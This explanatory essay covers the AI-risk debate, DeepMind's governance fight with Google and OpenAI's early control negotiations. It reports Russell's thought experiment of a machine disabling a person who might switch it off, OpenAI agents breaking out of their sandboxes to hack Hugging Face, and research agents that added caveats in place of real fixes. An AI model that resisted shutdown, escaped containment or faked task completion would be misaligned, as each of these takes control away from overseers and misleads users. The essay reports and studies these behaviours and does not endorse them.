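In April 2016 a New York Times employee asked Musk's office to respond to remarks by Mark Zuckerberg. According to the message, which is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that "unless we really mess something up", machines would always be subservient, not "superhuman". He thought an AI disaster much less likely than one caused by disease or violence. Musk replied that every powerful technology is a "double-edged sword" and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

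Other executives made similar remarks around then. Scientific American quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, comparing the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. Eric Schmidt of Google asked whether people wouldn't notice a takeover and turn the computers off.

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019) that AI systems can be intelligent without wanting power. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and said that this ability does not determine the goal. Orangutans, for example, are very intelligent but live mostly alone. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection favored ancestors that did, whereas nobody has bred AI systems for survival. LeCun and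 Zador worried more about weapons, lost jobs and failures in systems that people's lives depend on.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered them in a Facebook discussion. He imagined a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the machine off, and it is able to disable them, its best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling them to prevent this. The machine needs no survival instinct to act this way, because it can finish almost no task once it is off. LeCun replied that only an incompetent designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, or without a way to add more when it misbehaved.

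In this exchange, LeCun and Russell both accept that a badly specified goal could be dangerous, but LeCun expects engineers to notice the problem in time and correct it, as they do with other machines. Russell doubts that they can foresee every case, and a sufficiently capable system might resist the correction.

LeCun also argues that current methods will not produce human-level AI. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from text. He thinks a capable machine needs a "world model", which predicts the results of actions so that the machine can plan. At Brown University in 2026, he called the industry's bet that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

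If LeCun is right about language models, there may be more time. But his company is trying to remove the limitation he offers as reassurance. If it succeeds, he will have to rely only on his argument about goals and engineering.

Progress in 2026 has also made the claim about current methods harder to defend. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that AI was not smart enough to control humanity and would improve gradually. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because both are among the main skills needed to build better AI.

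In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yann LeCun said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had designed their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, "horribly" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called such incidents "totally preventable".

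He may well be right about the cause. But Zuckerberg's 2016 assurance depended on nobody messing up, and one of the world's best-funded laboratories had now done so. The incident counts against the expectation that competent engineers will catch these problems before they do damage, though it does not show that an AI wants to dominate people.

### Why did Geoffrey Hinton change his mind?

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. All three had developed deep learning, which Hinton and Bengio now fear. Bengio said in November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

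Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there. He told the New York Times that he had once expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but that he no longer thought so. His main reason was that neural networks running on computers can share what they learn far faster than people, who have to explain things to each other. A thousand copies of one network can each train on different material and then combine the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy gains what all of them have learned.

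When some readers took Hinton's resignation as a protest against Google, he wrote the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and later at the French institute Inria, finds none of this credible. In an interview with Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he described Hinton's argument as the belief that people have worked out how the brain works, can copy it in silicon and will get exponential growth by pooling what the copies learn, and he called this science fiction. His criticism works against any claim to have understood the brain, but Hinton's point about copies requires only networks that learn well and can share what they learn.

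Jordan also called the laboratories' appeals for a slowdown "theater" that would give them an excuse when they missed financial targets, and he described the young employees who resign as naive. He agreed with LeCun that bad engineering caused the Hugging Face hack, and remarked that chemical engineers would never permit explosions just to see how badly things could go. He may be right about some of the laboratories' motives, but a company with a selfish motive can still be telling the truth.

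### How did Meta come to pursue superintelligence?

In 2025 Meta, LeCun's employer, adopted the goal of superintelligence but did not share the fear of extinction. Nine years earlier, Zuckerberg had predicted that machines would not be "superhuman". In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a language model that fell short of its rivals. In June it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun had reported to Meta's chief product officer but now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025).

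LeCun confirmed on November 18, 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, five as founding director of Facebook's AI research laboratory and seven as chief AI scientist. Meta did not plan to invest in AMI Labs, but Fortune (2025) reported that the two companies intended to work together.

LeCun gave his side in a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder summarized in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different tests, and that Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. He described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled" and Wang as inexperienced in research. He also complained that product teams had for years chosen safe, proven ideas over his laboratory's new ones.

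This is LeCun's own account of a dispute with his former employer, Meta, although the reorganization is documented. They disagreed about scientific method and who was in charge, and extinction played no visible part in the dispute. LeCun lost because Meta wanted competitive language models quickly.

### Does the AGI goal hide present harms?

The best-known dispute over present harms took place at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Bender and other co-authors. They warned that training large language models used a lot of energy, that the training texts contained prejudice and were too numerous for anyone to inspect, and that fluent output could mislead people into thinking the model understood what it wrote.

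Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and how, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also sent colleagues an email criticizing the company's treatment of women and minorities. On December 2, 2020, Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately.

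Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the paper had arrived a day before its deadline, although reviews needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature reviews. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest.

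Mitchell had used a script to search her own correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. The two sides agree on much of what happened but not on why. Even by Google's account, managers could stop researchers from publishing criticism of a technology the company wanted to sell.

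Mitchell later co-wrote the paper with Blili-Hamelin. Gebru founded an independent research institute, DAIR, and examined why companies wanted AGI. She and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in 2024, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance people; effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good; and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations.

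Gebru and Torres traced the values behind the AGI project to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argued that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among people building AGI, who harm marginalized groups and centralize power while using words such as "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which engineers can write safety procedures. Engineers can test whether a bridge will hold a known load, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

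Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, including Jordan, raised a concern about power that does not depend on the history of eugenics. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), they argued that the effort to build autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate resources and decisions in "an engineering elite". Altman's 2015 plan to leave the hard decisions to five people fits that description fairly well. They preferred AI that helps people work together.

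Critics have questioned whether the seven movements belong together. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. The label groups people who disagree sharply, and it does little to explain the views of some people in AI. LeCun, for example, is trying to build human-level AI but told Forlini that effective altruism is "super toxic". More importantly, the origins of an idea do not show whether it is true. An uncontrollable AI would be just as dangerous if Legg and Hassabis had learned to fear AI from disreputable people.

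When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru's case in 2023, he said that her concerns were not as existentially serious as the prospect of machines taking over. Her supporters objected that the harms she described were already happening to people, while his were hypothetical.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether worry about existential risk reduces worry about immediate harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments measured public opinion, so they do not show whether a government or foundation that funds extinction research spends less on addressing discrimination.

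Refusing to discuss AGI also has a downside for the critics. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has mostly failed to engage with AI and has left the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who is not a neutral source. Still, people who think AGI is only hype will have little to say about who should control it.

Better models have weakened the "stochastic parrot" part of this position. The phrase suggested a program that strings words together without grasping their meaning, which is hard to reconcile with AI that does original mathematics. The argument about power has not weakened, because a few companies' ownership of AI matters more as AI becomes more capable.

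### Will institutions slow AI down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accepted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI could become as important as electricity and that its capabilities would probably keep increasing without limit. But they distinguished inventing new methods from building products, and both from people adopting those products, which takes much longer.

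Electricity is their main historical example. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. For AI, they cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

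Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool.

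Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compared it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the matter. They also discussed a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. They argued that nobody would give such a system that much power, because a robot that stole paperclips when its owner asked for them quickly would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

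They recommended defenses outside the model, such as better cybersecurity and screening of orders for dangerous biological material, and opposed restricting AI to a few trusted companies. They also made testable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Only a clear and lasting lead over the best human teams would refute that prediction.

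*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they are too quick to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is a normal technology, because the effects may be gradual only "at first". An AI company also does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt a new model. It can use the model on its own research immediately. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so before anyone had adopted them, when they were supposed to be in a sandbox.

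Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved somewhat closer to their opponents' views. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They now criticize people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged, as well as those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Even if AI discovers drugs faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years, and the researchers want to know how to speed up trials without making them less safe.

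They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The researchers gave an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers on AI. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and internet access. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

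The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Repeating one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

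This is useful evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers in mid-2026, but two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the test, had a public position that its results supported. More capable models already existed when the results came out, and the team planned to test them.

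On the whole, the view that institutions set the pace of AI has held up better in 2026 than the claim that current methods will not lead to AGI. The first view is still weakest on research inside the laboratories, which few outside institutions can slow.

### What do surveys of researchers show?

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent, and put differently worded questions to different respondents.

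| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| The same as the first question, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The median answer to the second question was twice the median answer to the first, although the second describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen and so cannot be more probable. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which suggests that few respondents had a settled number in mind. The average answer to the first question was about 16 percent, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The 85 percent of invited people who did not answer may have been less worried than those who did, or just busier.

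In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in its report *Future of AI Research*. The survey had no question about the probability of extinction. About 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which is close to LeCun's view. When they had to choose, 77 percent favored designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. But about 70 percent disagreed that researchers should halt work on AGI until people could fully control the resulting systems.

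Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do experts disagree on existential risk and P(doom)?* and found that they fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Some 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the idea in Russell's coffee example, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

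## Why did DeepMind fail to gain independence from Google?

Google owned DeepMind, funded it and came to depend on its work, and DeepMind's founders never found a way to make Google give up control. They had sold the company in January 2014 on the understanding that people outside Google would help decide what happened to AGI. Until 2021 they tried to turn this understanding into a legal structure.

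The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis talked to Mallaby for more than thirty hours, and Mallaby also drew on Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder from whom Hassabis is now estranged. The two men disagree about much, but both were on DeepMind's side of the negotiation, so the account of Google's reasons comes mostly from people who were disappointed by them. Journalists had already reported the outline, but most of the exact dates and sums come only from Mallaby.

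### What did Google promise in 2014?

Hassabis was not eager to sell DeepMind, but he disliked raising money, and his early backer Peter Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because the company was getting too expensive. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after a conversation in which Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google paid about $650 million and could supply the computers DeepMind needed.

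Under the sale's two safety terms, Google would set up an ethics and safety board, and nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work. The Economist reported in 2019 that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created, according to techyes' copy of the Verge article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. If that is right, Google agreed to give up ownership of the technology DeepMind was trying to build.

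Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell how the clause worked. Enforcing the clause would have been awkward, because the people with the most reason to complain about a breach by then worked for Google.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met once, in August 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's leaders describe their plans. In December Musk helped launch OpenAI, and Hoffman was one of its funders. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought the two men had used what they heard to "double-cross" him.

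Musk's emails with Altman partly support him. The two had agreed on a plan in June, so the meeting can't have given Musk the idea of a rival laboratory. But it also means he did something arguably worse by helping to plan a competitor while he sat on DeepMind's safety board.

DeepMind did not tell the public that the board had stopped meeting. When The Guardian asked Hassabis in January 2016 whether he would release any information about it, he said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," and described it as internal. A year later the newspaper wrote that this was the only on-the-record answer it had received since the sale, and that DeepMind would not say who was on the board or confirm that it had ever met. This answer is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's account, unless Hassabis meant a separate group of Google employees.

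The episode also exposed a problem with outside oversight. Few people in 2015 knew enough about AGI to judge DeepMind's plans, and some of those who did were rich enough to start their own laboratory.

### A board of nine

Later in 2015, Google reorganized itself under a holding company, Alphabet, which could own other businesses alongside Google. Google's driverless car unit, now called Waymo, soon became one of those businesses. Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind. According to people who knew of the talks, Alphabet executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, told him that AI was too important to the company's strategy for that. They also pointed out that Waymo would have many customers, while DeepMind had only Google.

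The founders kept trying, in an effort code-named Project Mario. They proposed a nine-member board to govern DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either company would need two of the independents to reach a majority of five. Without those two votes, Alphabet could not have ordered DeepMind to hand over a dangerous system, and the founders could not have released one over Alphabet's objections. Much would have depended on who picked the independents, a choice that had gone badly for the earlier board that met at SpaceX.

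Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, resisted the plan from November 2016. He had told shareholders that spring that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first", and he was rebuilding Google's products around AI. A board that Google did not control might one day have refused to supply Google with DeepMind's technology.

DeepMind's founders thought a single company should not control something as powerful as AGI. A company's directors answer to shareholders, who gain when a product comes out early and suffer only a small part of any harm it does. Google replied that it had paid for the research and needed the results. Pichai also had a duty to Google's shareholders, and giving away the company's most important technology would have been hard to explain to them.

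These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the founders were worried about AGI, which did not yet exist, and Pichai about existing products. A possible compromise would have left Google with DeepMind's ordinary technology and put the board in charge of AGI. But someone would have had to decide when an ordinary system had become AGI, and Google would then have lost a very valuable product. Improvements to Gemini, Google's main AI model, now count as both progress toward AGI and improvements to Google's search engine.

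### Could DeepMind have walked away?

Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help the founders leave if the talks failed. His support was surprising, given Hassabis's anger about SpaceX. Google owned DeepMind, so the founders would have had to resign, persuade colleagues to follow, and start again without their old code or Google's computers.

The billion-dollar pledge would have paid for roughly 18 months of losses at DeepMind's 2019 rate of £477 million (about $660 million) a year, and less if the new company had to buy its own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised far more as independent laboratories, but they had language models to show investors, while DeepMind in 2017 had a program that played Go.

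DeepMind also lacked an income of its own. In December 2015 it began talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about using AI to trade. It later pursued the idea alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers, until the project faded out. A profitable fund would have strengthened Hassabis's bargaining position, whether or not he saw trading as a way to pay for independence. All of the $7.8 billion in revenue DeepMind reported for the five years to 2024 came from other parts of Google.

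The founders nevertheless told their staff in June 2017 that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", which they wanted to serve the world in general. They probably did so at a staff retreat in Scotland that year, where people who knew of the event remembered the leaders announcing a plan to break away. No law defines a global interest company, so the founders would have had to build one out of existing legal forms. One candidate in Britain is the company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many charities use.

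In 2018, DeepMind and Alphabet reached the stage of a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points. It provided for $15 billion over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss, which suggests that Alphabet considered independence for DeepMind quite seriously. But Alphabet would have been spending more on DeepMind while having less control over it, and it never signed a final agreement.

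Suleyman, who had pushed harder than the other founders for an ethics board, left DeepMind before the talks ended. DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019 after complaints about how he treated staff, and he moved to a job at Google a few months later. The term sheet was already at least eight months old, so his departure does not explain why the talks failed, but it left DeepMind without its most persistent advocate of formal oversight.

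In April 2021 Hassabis told employees on a video call that the negotiations were over. The Wall Street Journal first reported this the next month, in an article that Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* excerpted. Google had told DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much Google had spent. An ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it. The founders had once proposed giving Alphabet a third of the seats.

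DeepMind's account was much milder. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures" over the years and still had "operational autonomy". Both accounts may be true, because a laboratory can choose its own experiments without any say in how its owner uses the results.

### Did Hassabis want oversight or control?

Around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed to Hassabis over dinner in Silicon Valley that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it would tell the other. The two would then work together, so that neither had a reason to cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined, according to people who knew about the conversation.

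Hassabis had reasons to be cautious. He believed the same group had already abused his trust once, and the deal would have helped a lagging laboratory more than a leading one. Still, the offer resembled the single, careful project he favored, except that he would have had to share it. Some people who know him say he wanted independence because he believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely.

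If so, the board of nine would have limited Alphabet's power over AGI more than Hassabis's. Independence would have moved decisions from Pichai to Hassabis and a few outsiders. That would have made the world safer only if they had made better decisions than Pichai, and the public would have gained no say. However, Hassabis did offer to accept a board that could outvote him, which most founders don't do.

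### Is personal influence a good substitute?

Hassabis concluded from the failed talks that he could do more for safety through personal influence than through governance structures. His experience gave him reason to think so, since the safety board met only once and the board of nine never met, while his position inside Google kept improving. After ChatGPT appeared, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. As head of Google DeepMind, he could affect every version of Gemini, whereas an independent DeepMind would have been one of Google's suppliers.

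The promotion gave Hassabis more influence, but over a company that now wanted to move faster. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he had told Time "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2023) said the merger would "accelerate our progress in AI" and also help it work "safely and responsibly".

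Military work gives a clearer test, because Google had made specific promises about it. One was a condition of the 2014 sale. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google also published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about one in twenty, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. They also asked for a new governance body to keep DeepMind's technology away from military customers, a small part of what the founders had failed to get. Google did not create one, and in February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together.

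He may have been outvoted in private, but he said publicly that the world had changed. A person can reasonably change his mind about weapons after a war in Europe, but a safeguard that depends on one man's judgment disappears when he changes his mind, whether or not his new view is correct. The board of nine could also have dropped the pledge, but at least two people from outside DeepMind would have had to agree.

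In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The 2014 condition, whatever legal force it once had, did not prevent the deal. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

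Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, spent months trying to stop the contract from inside. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch and wrote to the chief executive. He resigned in June. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* has one section on Hassabis's insistence that Google's AI principles "haven't changed" and another on the danger of building such a technology "on personal trust". Turner lost this argument and is not neutral, but he had tried Hassabis's method of seeking influence from inside, with much less power, and failed.

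An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have refused. OpenAI and xAI did not belong to Google, but they signed similar agreements. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory to refuse, and the Pentagon then labeled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. A DeepMind funded by $1.5 billion a year from Alphabet could have refused, but it would have had to consider how Alphabet, which sells computing to the government, might react.

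### What happened when Hassabis stepped aside?

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the daily work as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, which left the unit without its own chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted his memo to staff, in which he hoped to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability".

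Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the laboratory and moving power from London to California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Pichai does not seem to have forced Hassabis out. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said he had been handing over duties for at least a year and had not left the job against his will.

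The main weakness of relying on influence is that a successor doesn't inherit it, even when the leader leaves voluntarily. If Hassabis had held one of nine board seats, his vote would have passed to his successor. Kavukcuoglu took over his responsibilities but lacks a founder's reputation and a Nobel Prize, and he reports directly to the man who opposed DeepMind's independence.

Dean left Google on the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in it and sell it computing power. So Google can accept an independent AI company with a public purpose, at least when the company is new and Google's products do not depend on it.

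### What are DeepMind's employees asking for?

DeepMind's London staff have since renewed the search for a formal check. They began a union campaign in May 2026, after the Pentagon deal, although Nolan traces their anger to the removal of the weapons pledge. Google declined to recognize a union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

On November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a report in Wired, says about 1,000 employees were eligible. An official of one union said management had treated the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. Steinhorn's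 *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by December 1 organizers expected a vote soon among 1,200 people.

The employees behind this campaign object to what Google is doing with the AI it already has, and are not driven by fear of extinction. Steinhorn's two anonymous organizers talked about the Israeli military's use of the technology in Gaza and about AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) attributes research engineer Sofia Liguori's resignation in October to current military contracts and not to "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". The founders, by contrast, wanted to prevent one company from controlling a future AGI.

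The organizers want a contract that lets employees refuse work on ethical grounds, for instance on systems that automate killing. A recognized union has an advantage over relying on Hassabis, because Google would have to bargain with it no matter who ran DeepMind. But the right to refuse would only protect individual employees from having to build something. Google could still give the job to its engineers in California, or sell the Pentagon a model that the London office had already finished.

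## Who was supposed to control AGI at OpenAI?

OpenAI had no owner, so its founders had to decide among themselves who would control AGI, whereas DeepMind's founders spent years bargaining with an owner. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders came close to giving that control to Elon Musk.

The founders did much of their bargaining in writing. The messages are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and OpenAI has published its own commentary on them. There is no such record of the phone calls and meetings, so OpenAI's account is the only source for a few of the demands attributed to Musk.

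### Why did OpenAI need so much money?

At first the founders thought they needed talent more than machines. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce those ideas, and that big clusters of computers "play a less important role". OpenAI could be choosy about its suppliers. That September Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote its products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement within days.

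By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, because researchers had learned to join hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) in a single experiment. Before that, a laboratory with many computers could run many experiments at once but could not run one large experiment much faster than anyone else, so a university could compete with Google. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown 10 to 100 times.

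Sutskever set out the consequences on July 12 in an email titled "The business of building AGI". He argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of longer experiments, he wrote, and if an experiment is shorter they use a bigger model, so the speed of the hardware limits what anyone can discover. He compared AI researchers with physicists whose particle accelerator is too small. He admitted that several ideas were still missing, but expected people to find them once they could run the right experiments.

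OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. A rich donor could have paid for that. But Sutskever also wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, and that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

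Sutskever did not show how he got to $10 billion, and some of his other forecasts in the email were badly wrong, such as his prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. The $10 billion figure now looks low, since Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing power would reach it in eight months, but it was ten times the funding OpenAI had announced at its launch. Musk gave about $44 million between 2016 and 2020.

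A nonprofit has few ways to raise $10 billion. It has no shares to sell, lenders want to see income, and donors get nothing back. A company can offer investors part of the profits from AGI, which might be enormous. In January 2018, Greg Brockman reported finding some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments" in his fundraising conversations.

The argument from computing power depends on the unstated assumption that OpenAI had to build AGI itself. A nonprofit that studied safety or advised governments would not have needed the largest cluster in the world. But Sutskever's first requirement for OpenAI was to have the best AI results every year, which followed from the founders' belief that it mattered who built AGI first.

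Musk accepted the case for a company. After a meeting with him on July 13, Brockman wrote that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now". On July 21 Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI as perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". So at least one founder did not expect a private company to own AGI in the end.

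On August 11, OpenAI's program beat leading players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk told the others it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the victory "the triggering event".

### What did Musk ask for?

The founders then negotiated over the new company for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, talked to Brockman and Sutskever at the end of August and sent Musk a list of seven unresolved questions. She stressed that she was only passing on what she had heard. Only one of their demands seemed non-negotiable to her. They wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if anyone created it.

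They were willing to let Musk run the company at the start. Zilis thought they would accept him having near-full control if he put in five to ten hours a week, as long as a wider group could overrule him in an extreme case and he gave up control after two or three years. In July Sutskever had forecast that AGI was at least six years away, so if he was right, Musk would have given up control before AGI existed.

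They also disagreed about money. Brockman leaned toward equal shares, which Zilis thought was a mistake. She sketched a compromise in which Brockman and Sutskever would each get a little more than a tenth of Musk's stake. Musk replied seven minutes later, calling it "very annoying" and asking her to encourage the two men to go and start a company.

The talks continued anyway. On September 4, either Brockman (according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*) or Zilis (according to OpenAI) wrote in a text message that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. OpenAI also says, though no published email confirms it, that Musk said on a call that he did not care about the shares personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

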